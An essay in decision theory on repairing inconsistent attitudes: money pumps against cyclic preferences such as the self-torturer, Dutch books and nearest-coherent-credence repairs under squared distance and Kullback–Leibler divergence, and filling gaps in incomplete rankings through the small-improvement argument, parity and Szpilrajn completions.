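Suppose it were rational to decline the first lock. The man would then still be rational when he heard the second offer. If it were rational to decline that too, he would accept the third, since he prefers 1 to 0. But he prefers 2 to 1, so he should accept the second offer. Declining the first lock therefore leads to 2, and he prefers $0^-$ to 2, so it is not rational to decline. This argument assumes nothing about how he would behave after an irrational choice. If a one-cent difference would not change any of his preferences, however much he was already paying, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the series until he pays more than a million dollars at the first offer.

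### Replies for the cyclic chooser

Schick could also have replied that paying for 0 when you could have had it for free may be worse than having 0 and a little less money. If the man feels this way, he can prefer 2 to paying for the lock. Gustafsson answers that the man knows he won't keep 0 for free if he declines, because his preferences will lead him to 2, so he should treat the free option as already lost. This is a strong answer to someone who accepts backward induction, but it requires the man to treat his future choices as fixed, like the past.

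Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic preferences with a rule called self-regulation. As Gustafsson explains it, an agent should avoid, if possible, any choice that may lead to a result he would have rejected when choosing among all the available results at once. The self-torturer would never pick $0^-$ from a list that included 0, so he declines to pay for the lock. Ahmed adds that even if backward induction shows that such an agent is irrational, he still avoids exploitation.

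Gustafsson has a money pump for this agent too. Suppose a lottery will set the dial at 0, 1 or 2 with equal chances. Before the lottery, the owner offers to make no further offers after it if the man pays one fee. If he refuses, the owner will wait for the result and then offer him the setting he prefers to it, for two fees. The man knows that he would accept, because he would pay to go from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 0. He would then have equal chances of the same three settings, minus two fees, so he does better to pay one fee at the start. He could have kept the lottery for free by refusing both offers. Self-regulation doesn't help, because it forbids results the agent would have rejected from the full list only when he can avoid them, and the man would have rejected both of the results he can expect.

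The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects to the standards by which the argument judges the agent. Backward induction makes sense if a rational agent aims, at each moment, for whatever he then prefers among the options still open. The complaint that he paid for something he could have had for free makes sense if he should do well by his preferences over the options open at the start. According to Gustafsson, Thoma argues that neither standard supports both the backward induction and the complaint, and that adopting both standards produces conflicts. The self-torturer faces such a conflict at setting 1 if he judged 1 the best of the three at the outset, because the first standard favours moving on and the second favours stopping. Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for agents who satisfy expected utility theory, so the conflict counts against the agent's preferences. That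 reply is convincing only if both are standards of rationality, which Thoma's opponent has to show separately.

Rabinowicz, who discovered the first of these pumps, doesn't think it proves cyclic preferences irrational. He compares the agent to a couple who share their money but make decisions separately. If one of them prefers y to x and x to z, and the other prefers z to y, an exploiter can lead them through a losing cycle of trades, though neither has cyclic preferences and each acts sensibly. A single person at different times might be like the couple. Gustafsson, answering a similar comparison by the philosopher Brian Hedden, says that the members of a group are exploited because they want different things, whereas a person in a money pump has the same preferences throughout. This is a real difference, because the self-torturer's preferences are the same every week, so disagreement can't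 explain his loss as it explains the couple's.

### Letting small differences count

If the man does decide to change his preferences, he can keep preferring setting 0 to the last setting and conclude that some single step isn't worth the money, or he can give up that preference and take every step. On the short dial, reversing one preference can be enough for either repair.

If he has a utility function u that ranks 0 above 1,000, then

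$$u(1000) - u(0) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000} \big[u(n) - u(n-1)\big] < 0$$

and at least one term in the sum must be negative. So there must be a step that makes him worse off, whether or not he can feel it. To take some invented figures, suppose he would pay $20 to avoid the pain added by the first step, $60 to avoid that of the second, $100 for the third, and so on, with each step worse than the last by $40. The pain of step 250 is then worth $9,980, and that of step 251 is worth $10,020. He stops at 250 with two and a half million dollars. The pain of all thousand steps comes to twenty million dollars, twice what they pay.

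This repair greatly strengthens the weak concern. A single step's pain previously had no weight against $10,000, but now it outweighs that sum at 750 of the 1,000 steps. With other figures, he would stop somewhere else or never start, and consistency gives no reason to prefer one set of figures over another.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong and that standard theory doesn't lead to foreseeable self-torture. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, describes Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution. During a trial period, the self-torturer repeatedly tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. Since the first and last settings feel very different, the frequency of his descriptions must change somewhere along the dial. He might call one setting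 "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and "moderately painful" otherwise, but call the next "slightly painful" only 96 percent of the time. A reasonable person would take this as evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more, even though he can't feel the difference.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) go further and argue that the original description contradicts itself. If setting 0 causes no discomfort and every setting feels the same as its neighbour, then no setting causes any discomfort, including the last. The argument doesn't require the wearer to have unlimited perception. They give the example of a meter that reads only in whole kilovolts. As the voltage rises in tiny steps, one of those steps must change the reading from 0 to 1.

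They can also explain why the original description seems plausible. Perhaps settings 750 and 751 feel the same when the wearer moves directly between them, but when he comes to each directly from 0, he reports "very great pain" 49 percent of the time at 750 and 51 percent at 751. Comparing only neighbouring settings would hide the difference. Gustafsson makes a related point about cups of coffee, which also applies to the short dial. Setting 2 feels worse than 0 but no worse than 1, so the wearer can tell 0 from 1 indirectly, by comparing each with 2.

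Even if he notices the extra pain, he may still think that such a slight increase could never outweigh $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute this to a shortcut people often take. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, they ignore the first respect and decide by the second. Suppose the chance of feeling slight discomfort at any moment is 18 percent at setting 10 and 19 percent at setting 11. The man judges these chances to be similar and considers only the money. But when he compares the first and last settings, he decides by the pain, which he ignored in each of the thousand smaller comparisons. Voorhoeve and Binmore expect a rational person who saw this to revise the preferences. They add that near the top of the dial the money might start to seem similar too, since $9,910,000 is not much more than $9,900,000.

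Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels right now, in which case it is irrelevant that he would describe neighbouring settings differently on other occasions. They also think the puzzle can arise without any hidden differences in feeling. Many smokers believe that a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the illness it is likely to cause, yet always prefer to have the next cigarette. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer and gives the same pleasure. Then every choice is exactly like the one before, and there is no point at which the smoker should stop.

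There is still a consistent answer, but it is a severe one. Let each cigarette give pleasure worth g and carry a chance p of causing a cancer whose cost is L. If the smoker thinks that N cigarettes are not worth it, then

$$Ng < L\,\big[1-(1-p)^N\big] \leq NpL$$

and so g is less than pL. The first cigarette wasn't worth its risk either, and the smoker should never have started. The self-torturer's repair allowed him 250 steps. Here the small risk that the smoker used to dismiss rules out every cigarette. Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that this repair leaves no room for smoking in moderation, which is what many people in this position would like.

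Tenenbaum and Raffman try to solve the puzzle while keeping all the intuitive preferences. They say that some projects are vague, meaning that there is no particular moment at which one completes them, and they apply ordinary reasoning about means and ends to such projects. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, doubts that this calls for a new theory of rational choice. The sorites is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough of them must. If vague projects merely produce new instances of that paradox, they are not a special problem for decision theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's puzzle does not rest on the sorites, but Elson thinks this argument fails.

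The man could instead give up his preference for 0 over the last setting. He would then rank the settings by money alone and turn the dial all the way up. The axioms permit both this and stopping at 250. He has good grounds for trusting the large comparison over the small ones, because he has tried the last setting and knows what it is like, whereas he formed his preferences between neighbouring settings by overlooking a difference or choosing to ignore it. But those grounds depend on how he formed each preference, which the cycle itself doesn't show.

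In other cycles, counting small differences strengthens nothing. Rabinowicz discusses an example of Schumm's with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer can tell two shades of a colour apart only if they are different enough. Suppose these scores represent how much the buyer likes each shade, and that a difference of one point is too small to see:

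| Box | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The buyer prefers Y to X for its blue ball, Z to Y for its green ball and X to Z for its red ball, and sees no other differences. If the buyer also counts the invisible differences, each box scores three points, and the buyer no longer prefers any box to another.

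## Repairing probabilities that add up to more than one

Probabilities can be inconsistent too, and because they are numbers, we can calculate how much each repair changes them. Suppose a commuter gives a probability of 0.90 to the train being on time, 0.30 to it being late and 0.02 to it being cancelled. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.22. The small probability of a cancellation is like a weak concern, since a repair may erase it, keep it or raise it.

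### The Dutch book

A bookmaker offers the commuter three bets, each paying $100 if its outcome happens. By the commuter's own probabilities, the fair prices are $90, $30 and $2, so the commuter buys all three for $122. Exactly one bet will pay, whatever the train does. The commuter gets $100 back and loses $22. With a payout of S on each bet, the sure loss is

$$S\,(0.90 + 0.30 + 0.02 - 1) = 0.22\,S$$

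If the probabilities had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the bets from the commuter instead.

The bet on a cancellation adds only $2 to the commuter's guaranteed loss of $22. Without it, the commuter would pay $120 for the other two bets and get back $100 at most. Lowering the small probability to zero therefore wouldn't be enough to stop the Dutch book. The commuter could stop it without changing that probability, by lowering either 0.90 to 0.68 or 0.30 to 0.08. Any three probabilities that add up to 1 would prevent a Dutch book, even if they made the commuter certain that the train will be cancelled.

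### Two ways to find the nearest probabilities

Credences are degrees of belief, and they are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, describes a natural way to repair incoherent credences, which is to adopt the closest coherent ones. The result depends on how one measures closeness, and Pettigrew concentrates on two popular measures.

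Let $c_i$ be the original credences and $q_i$ the repaired ones. The first measure is squared distance:

$$\sum_i (q_i - c_i)^2$$

The commuter's credences of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.02 add up to 1.22. To minimise the sum of the squared changes, one would lower each credence by the same amount, 0.22/3, or about 0.073. That gives 0.827, 0.227 and −0.053, but a probability can't be negative. The third credence therefore stops at 0, and the other two, which add up to 1.20, each fall by 0.10. The commuter ends up with (0.80, 0.20, 0).

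The second measure, the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes from information theory:

$$\sum_i \left( q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{c_i} - q_i + c_i \right)$$

It is smallest when the ratio $q_i/c_i$ is the same for every outcome, so one divides each credence by the total:

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{1.22},\ \frac{0.30}{1.22},\ \frac{0.02}{1.22}\right) \approx (0.738,\ 0.246,\ 0.016)$$

| Repaired credences | Squared distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Sum of the three changes |
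|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.20, 0) | 0.0204 | 0.0447 | 0.22 |
| (0.738, 0.246, 0.016) | 0.0293 | 0.0211 | 0.22 |

Each repair is the closest to the original probabilities by a different measure of distance, and the two are equally close if distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. The first keeps the difference of 0.60 between "on time" and "late". The second keeps the odds between outcomes, so "on time" is still 45 times as probable as "cancelled".

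Dividing by the total never reduces a positive probability to zero. Minimizing squared distance did so to the probability of a cancellation because the other two probabilities together exceeded one by so much. If the commuter had started with 0.82, 0.20 and 0.02, each number would have fallen by only 0.013, leaving the probability of a cancellation at 0.007. Minimizing squared distance can also make a small credence much larger. Pettigrew imagines a flu expert, Amira, whose credence is 0.5 that the next pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it won't. This method adds 0.2 to both, which triples the smaller one, whereas dividing by the total raises it only to 0.17.

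The difference between 0 and 0.016 affects what the commuter can learn. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the probability of each outcome by how likely the evidence is given that outcome, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If the commuter hears an announcement that is 100 times as likely if the train is cancelled as it is otherwise, a probability of 0.016 rises to about 0.63, while a probability of 0 stays at 0 however many announcements follow.

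### Which repair is more accurate

De Finetti, who helped develop the Dutch book argument, also used a penalty for inaccurate credences, known as the Brier score. It counts each outcome as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the credences. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a lower penalty in every possible case. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove this for every "proper" penalty, meaning one that people expect to minimise by stating their real credences. They also prove that no alternative to coherent credences has a lower penalty in every possible case.

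One proper penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence in whatever happened, plus the amount by which the credences exceed 1 in total. The commuter's penalties are as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Penalty and outcome | Original credences | (0.80, 0.20, 0) | (0.738, 0.246, 0.016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, on time | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.130 |
| Squared, late | 1.300 | 1.280 | 1.113 |
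| Squared, cancelled | 1.860 | 1.680 | 1.572 |
| Logarithmic, on time | 0.325 | 0.223 | 0.304 |
| Logarithmic, late | 1.424 | 1.609 | 1.403 |
| Logarithmic, cancelled | 4.132 | infinite | 4.111 |

Each repair is guaranteed to lower the penalty that matches its measure of distance, but not the other penalty. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) similarly find that becoming less incoherent can guarantee better accuracy, provided one combines suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy.

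Someone who accepts the squared penalty can still give a cancellation some probability. Credences of (0.79, 0.19, 0.02) also have a lower squared penalty than the original in all three cases, and so do (0.78, 0.18, 0.04), which double the probability of a cancellation. Choosing (0.80, 0.20, 0) over these also requires the principle that a repair should change as little as possible. Under the logarithmic penalty, coherent credences are guaranteed to improve on the original only if they give a cancellation a probability between about 0.016 and 0.037. No coherent credences are guaranteed to improve on the original under both penalties.

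The philosopher Aaron Bronfman based an objection on the fact that different penalties can favor different replacements. If several penalties are legitimate and no single replacement is better by all of them, it is unclear that anything is wrong with the original credences. In *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2018) thinks the objection succeeds unless one can narrow down the penalties. Even if one of them is the true measure of inaccuracy, a person who doesn't know which one may be unable to name credences that are sure to be more accurate.

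James Joyce, who revived the accuracy argument in 1998, doesn't think it has to supply replacement credences. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, he treats penalties as tools for assessing credences from outside, and says that criticising someone's credences doesn't imply they should do anything. Pettigrew agrees that a person needn't adopt credences that are sure to be more accurate than their own, but denies that Bronfman's objection assumes they must. Joyce's position seems right for the commuter, whose credences are clearly faulty even if nobody can say which one is wrong.

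Pettigrew would allow only the squared penalty, partly because he thinks the distance between two sets of credences should be the same in both directions. Among the measures he considers legitimate, only squared distance has this property. He acknowledges the serious objection that squared distance supports learning rules that seem defective, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence fits conditionalization.

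The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* raises a more basic problem for one earlier defence of squared differences, which gave no reason to prefer them to plain differences. With plain differences, someone with a credence of 1/3 in each of three outcomes always gets a total penalty of 4/3, while someone with an incoherent credence of 0 in all three always gets a penalty of only 1. Plain differences therefore can't be the right measure if accuracy is to support coherence, but rejecting them for that reason assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

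### Repairing real estimates

Psychologists and computer scientists have applied the nearest-point method to real judgments. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent answers, but the researchers found coherent probabilities close to the students' estimates. In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), Osherson and Vardi extended the idea to panels of experts whose estimates conflict. They minimised squared distance and, according to Pettigrew, were mainly interested in whether a computer could feasibly do the calculation.

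With several experts, one can repair each expert's credences and then average them, or average first and then repair the result. Pettigrew gives Amira a colleague, Benito, with credences of 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose Benito's opinion gets 60 percent of the weight and Amira's gets 40. Dividing each expert's credences by their total and then averaging gives a probability of 0.48 for a pandemic in 2019, while averaging first gives 0.44. Repairing the credences by minimizing squared distance gives 0.46 in either order. Dividing by the total also gives the same answer in both orders if the experts are combined by geometric averages, which multiply credences together instead of adding them. So for those who think the order shouldn't matter, a reason for averaging in one of these ways can also be a reason for choosing a particular measure of distance.

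Many people can't make all their credences coherent because they have too many to check. Staffel's *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) compares ways of measuring how incoherent someone is, including the distance to the nearest coherent credences and the size of the sure loss in a Dutch book. Measures based on sure loss have to adjust for the stakes, since the commuter would lose $220 instead of $22 if each bet paid $1,000.

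Partial repairs can help by both standards. If the commuter moves halfway to (0.80, 0.20, 0), the credences become 0.85, 0.25 and 0.01. The sure loss falls from $22 to $11 and the squared penalty falls whichever outcome occurs, while the commuter still allows for a cancellation. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek credits Staffel with showing that a step like this is always available, though he thinks her explanation of why being less incoherent is good needs a small amendment.

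### Looking at the timetable records

Both nearest-point repairs use only the three numbers, not their sources. If the commuter took the 0.02 from years of railway records but guessed the other two, the sensible repair leaves 0.02 alone. One way to do this is to weight the squared changes, so that changing a well-founded number counts for more. Each number then falls by an amount inversely proportional to its weight. If the weight on 0.02 is enormous and the other two weights are equal, the result is about (0.79, 0.19, 0.02). If the weights are 1/0.90, 1/0.30 and 1/0.02, the result is the same as dividing by 1.22. The weights play the same role as Haret and Wallner's ranking of which preferences to give up last, and consistency doesn't determine either the weights or the ranking.

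Looking up the other two numbers would be better still. Suppose the records show that 75 percent of trains are on time, 23 percent are late and 2 percent are cancelled. The commuter should adopt those figures, even though they aren't guaranteed to improve on the original credences under either penalty. If the train is on time, their squared penalty is 0.116, compared with 0.100 for the original credences. Fitting the evidence is more important than a guarantee of better accuracy in every case. Daoust (2020) points out that perfectly consistent credences can still be inaccurate or improbable on the evidence.

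Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson used a conflict of this kind to challenge the accuracy argument. Pettigrew (2012), in *Roundtable on Coherence*, describes their example, in which someone has a credence of 0.1 in each of three propositions and evidence that requires a credence of at most 0.1 in the first. This person must either ignore the evidence or keep credences that are certain to be less accurate than some alternative set. One reply is that evidence can't impose such a limit, because all evidence consists of propositions. But the commuter's records are propositions about past trains, and they still make some credences much more reasonable than others.

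Incoherent credences can still need repair after someone gathers evidence. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, note that conditionalization isn't defined for someone who starts with incoherent credences, and they extend a Dutch book argument to such people. According to Babic, whether new evidence makes an incoherent person more or less coherent can depend on luck. The commuter avoids these difficulties by replacing the guesses with the recorded frequencies instead of updating the guesses.

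### What preferences lack

The commuter can check these credences against what happens. The train will be on time, late or cancelled, and records of earlier trains are evidence about which. If someone gives a cancellation a probability of 0 and the train is then cancelled, they learn that the probability was wrong. One can also use least squares to find the utilities closest to a set of inconsistent preferences, but no comparable event later shows whether those utilities were accurate.

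Some preferences rest on beliefs that evidence can correct. The self-torturer learned what the last setting was like by trying it, and a diner may prefer mushroom pizza because of a false belief about how it tastes. But someone who knows all the relevant facts may still have to decide how much a friend's comfort matters compared with their own pleasure. Some philosophers think truths about value would settle this, in which case preferences may be more like probabilities than they seem. If there are no such truths, a person who resolves a conflict by ceasing to care about the friend has made no error that evidence could reveal.

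## Two careers, a small raise and the gaps in a ranking

A person who has never decided how much one concern matters compared with another may have no preference between options that serve different concerns, which leaves a gap in their ranking. They can fill the gap without giving up any existing preference, whereas the pizza eater could remove a cycle only by giving one up.

### A raise that settles nothing

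The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better to this person. As with the penny added to the apple, a small raise in the lawyer's pay can show whether they are indifferent. The person prefers law with the raise to law without it, but may still not prefer it to the clarinet. Write L for the legal career, L⁺ for the same career with the raise, and C for the clarinet. If the person were indifferent between L and C, then

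$$L^+ \succ L \quad\text{and}\quad L \sim C \quad\text{would imply}\quad L^+ \succ C$$

by transitivity. Since they don't prefer L⁺ to C, they weren't indifferent.

Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at such an argument about preferences in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Raz and Derek Parfit later applied it to value. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but neither poet is better or worse than the novelist.

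The argument relies on transitivity, which may fail for the coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The drinker prefers three lumps to one but doesn't prefer three to two, so two lumps pass the test for a gap with one lump. Yet the drinker may simply be indifferent between cups that taste the same, and those indifferences may not be transitive. This explanation doesn't fit the careers, because the person can easily tell law from the clarinet and can see exactly how much the raise is worth.

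### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Philosophers disagree about what is missing in such cases. They mostly discuss whether one career is better than the other, and call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The simplest explanation is that the person doesn't know which career is better, or whether they are exactly equal. Andersson and Herlitz, in the 2022 essay collection *Value Incommensurability*, reply that more study wouldn't settle some comparisons, such as whether deafness or muteness is worse for someone's health. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that the unknown fact is how much hearing matters compared with speech, which medical research wouldn't reveal. But ignorance still doesn't explain why the person has no preference. Someone who follows expected utility theory deals with ignorance by assigning probabilities, and will then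 either prefer one career or be so evenly balanced between them that any raise would decide the choice.

John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. "Better" is vague, like "bald" or "red", and there are many ways to make it precise, which philosophers call sharpenings. A comparison is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Law is better than the clarinet on some sharpenings and worse on others, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse. The raise changes the answer on only a few sharpenings.

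Broome once argued that vagueness must explain every such case. Suppose we compare the legal career with a range of musical careers, from dismal to splendid, and some in the middle are definitely not better than law, worse than it or equal to it. Because "better" is vague, this band of careers would have blurred edges. Near the upper edge, law would definitely not be better than music, but it would be unsettled whether music was better than law. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that music is definitely better in that case, because it has the stronger claim to be better. The blurred edge would then disappear, so the band can't exist.

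In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson gave a counterexample that Broome now accepts. Elson prefers to spend holidays in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must be definitely large. Applied to France and China, the principle also implies that France is definitely not large. Broome still finds the principle attractive for ordinary comparisons, but no longer treats it as a proof.

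Chang's main objection to the vagueness view is that we can settle vague questions by stipulation. We can decide to count a borderline bald man as bald, and there is nothing left to find out. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang imagines a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings. If the teacher declares one of them more beautiful, the question of how they compare is still open, even though little depends on it. One reply is that stipulation doesn't settle questions about value the way it settles questions about baldness. Chang answers that if vagueness about value can't be resolved like other vagueness, it is unclear what calling it vagueness explains. This is a serious objection to Broome's account of value, but it has less force for preferences. If the person decides how much pay matters and chooses accordingly from then on, they have acquired a preference, whether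 or not one career is better.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes instead that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang reserves "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation at all, and argues that hard cases aren't like that. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. A small difference of one kind can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with each earlier sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

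Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "is comparable with" is itself vague and that Chang's argument illicitly depends on that vagueness. This doesn't show that parity is impossible, but it seems the strongest objection, since the paradox shows that many steps can each look harmless and still lead to a false conclusion.

Włodek Rabinowicz holds that one option is better than another if rationality requires preferring it, and that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. A person could then have a complete ranking of careers even though some are on a par. Chang reaches a similar result, holding that someone whose reasons have run out can create a new reason to choose one career by committing to it. On the ignorance view, however, there is one correct way to fill the gap, and the person could get it wrong.

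### Filling gaps one at a time

In 1930 the Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved a theorem that applies whichever explanation is right. Any transitive ranking with gaps can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all the original strict preferences. The extended ranking is called a completion.

The proof fills one gap at a time. Suppose the person has no view on x and y, and we place x above y. Transitivity then requires us to place everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as. This can't contradict an existing preference. If some option a is at least as good as x, y is at least as good as some option b, and b was already at least as good as a, then

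$$y \succsim b \succsim a \succsim x$$

and the person already ranked y at least as high as x, so there was no gap. We could equally have placed y above x. Repeating the step fills every gap in a finite ranking. For infinite rankings, Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that a completion exists but, as *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) notes, it isn't constructive.

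The person choosing a career has one strict preference, for L⁺ over L, and two gaps, between C and L and between C and L⁺. Placing C above L⁺ fills both gaps, because C must then also rank above L, but if they only place C above L, they still have to compare it with L⁺. Five of the thirteen complete and transitive rankings of three options keep the preference for L⁺ over L, whereas none could keep all three preferences in a cycle.

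The economist Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition for a completion to exist in 1976. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a paper on comparing the preferences of different agents, uses this result to show that a partial ranking it constructs can become a complete one. The original ranking needn't be transitive, but it must not contain a chain

$$x_1 \succsim x_2 \succsim \cdots \succsim x_n \quad\text{with}\quad x_n \succ x_1$$

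No chain of comparisons that returns to its starting option may include a strict preference. The pizza eater's cycle violates this condition, and adding missing preferences between other options wouldn't fix it.

A single strict preference is enough to violate the condition if the other comparisons are indifferences. The coffee drinker who prefers three lumps to one, but is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, has to change at least one of these comparisons. If the drinker instead has no view on the neighbouring cups, they can complete the ranking and still prefer three lumps to one. Likewise, someone who preferred L⁺ to L but was indifferent between C and both versions of the legal career would be inconsistent. The small-improvement argument shows that the person has gaps instead, so they can keep all their existing preferences.

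Broome's kind of reasoning only adds attitudes, so it can't remove a cycle. It can fill gaps, provided that no addition creates a cycle. Suzumura's condition guarantees that a completion exists, but the agent still has to choose one. Whether the agent has to fill its gaps is a separate question.

### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, called completeness "very dubious" as an idealisation, and in 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote that it was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Aumann kept the other axioms, with a weaker form of continuity, and looked for a single utility function that gives one option a higher expected value than another whenever the agent strictly prefers it, and gives the two equal values whenever the agent is indifferent. An agent who maximises such a function never chooses an option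 when it prefers another available one. But the function ranks every pair of options, so it doesn't show which pairs the agent had left unranked.

A set of utility functions preserves that information. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, show that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

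$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

The agent considers p at least as good as q when every function ranks p at least as high as q. Its ranking has a gap when some functions rank p higher and others rank q higher. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, compares such an agent to a coalition that acts only on unanimous judgments.

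For the careers, suppose U contains two functions, one scoring pay and the other scoring enjoyment. The legal career L scores (10, 4), the clarinet career C scores (4, 10), and L⁺ scores (10.5, 4). Both functions rank L⁺ at least as high as L, and the pay function ranks it higher, so the person prefers L⁺. The two functions rank C and L in opposite orders, and likewise C and L⁺.

If the person fills the gaps in a way that satisfies all the axioms, they will rank options by a weighted average. Let w be the weight on pay and 1 − w the weight on enjoyment. Then

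$$u(L) = 4 + 6w, \qquad u(L^+) = 4 + 6.5w, \qquad u(C) = 10 - 6w$$

L and C are equal when w is 0.50, while L⁺ and C are equal when w is 6/12.5, or 0.48.

| Weight on pay | Complete ranking |
|---|---|
| below 0.48 | C, then L⁺, then L |
| 0.48 | C and L⁺ tied, then L |
| between 0.48 and 0.50 | L⁺, then C, then L |
| 0.50 | L⁺, then C and L tied |
| above 0.50 | L⁺, then L, then C |

These are the five completions that Szpilrajn's theorem allows. The raise makes law the favourite only if the weight on pay is between 0.48 and 0.50, or if it is exactly 0.50 and the raise breaks a tie. Someone who hasn't decided between weights of, say, 0.3 and 0.7 therefore has no reason to expect a small raise to settle the choice. A large enough raise would settle it. At a weight of 0.3, law ties with the clarinet when its pay score rises from 10 to 18, and any larger raise makes law preferable at every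 weight in that range. If the person hasn't ruled out any weight between 0 and 1, no raise is large enough.

The weights also show how the raise can help law without making it better than the clarinet. The raise increases the share of weights at which law beats the clarinet from 50 to 52 percent. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome suggests something similar about vagueness, that an option comes closer to being definitely better as more sharpenings favour it.

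Gaps between outcomes don't always produce gaps between lotteries. Caspar Hare describes a puzzle in which someone must choose between two gambles on one coin. Let C⁺ be the clarinet with the same small raise, scoring (4.5, 10). The first gamble gives L⁺ on heads and C⁺ on tails, and the second gives C on heads and L on tails. However the coin lands, the person doesn't prefer what the first gamble gives to what the second would have given. But the first gamble has expected scores of (7.5, 7) and the second has (7, 7). The person prefers the first because it is better for pay and equally good for enjoyment. Every weighted average that gives pay some weight is also higher for the first. Hare agrees that the person should take the first gamble, and calls this taking the sugar.

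Filling the gaps keeps every preference, but it may rule out choices that the person could have made before. Suppose there is also a job in a music publisher's legal department that scores (6.5, 6.5). The person has no preference between it and either L or C, so they could reasonably take it. But no weighted average ranks it above both, because at every weight either L or C scores at least 7. The person would also prefer a coin toss between L and C to this job, since the toss has expected scores of (7, 7). Someone who likes the job as a compromise that avoids an extreme might have to give it up.

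### How small a weight can become

Suppose the person prefers any gain in enjoyment that costs nothing in pay. Compare two jobs with the same pay, one of which scores d points higher for enjoyment. The difference in their utilities is

$$(1-w)\,d$$

which is positive whenever w is less than 1. If w is exactly 1, the two jobs are tied and the person has lost a strict preference. A completion can therefore reduce the weight on enjoyment to any positive number, but not to zero.

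The remaining weight may make little practical difference. If enjoyment has a weight of 0.0001, the clarinet's six-point advantage in enjoyment can offset a pay difference of only about 0.0006 points. The person would become a lawyer in almost any realistic situation, but would still prefer the more enjoyable of two jobs with the same pay.

The person loses this protection if they adopt one of the functions in U. Evren points out that the set in Dubra and colleagues' theorem may include functions that turn a strict preference into a tie. The pay function, for example, gives jobs scoring (10, 4) and (10, 5) the same utility, so someone who maximises it might take the less enjoyable job for no extra money. A completion must keep every strict preference, which requires a function that gives weight to both pay and enjoyment.

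At least one preference must also depend on the concern alone. If the person ranks only L, L⁺ and C as sure options, their one strict preference is for the raise. Giving enjoyment no weight would keep that preference, but giving pay no weight would lose it. Adding lotteries to the ranking rules out giving enjoyment no weight. A lottery with a 1/13 chance of C and otherwise L⁺ has expected scores of 10 for pay and about 4.46 for enjoyment. The person prefers this lottery to L, but would be indifferent between them if enjoyment had no weight.

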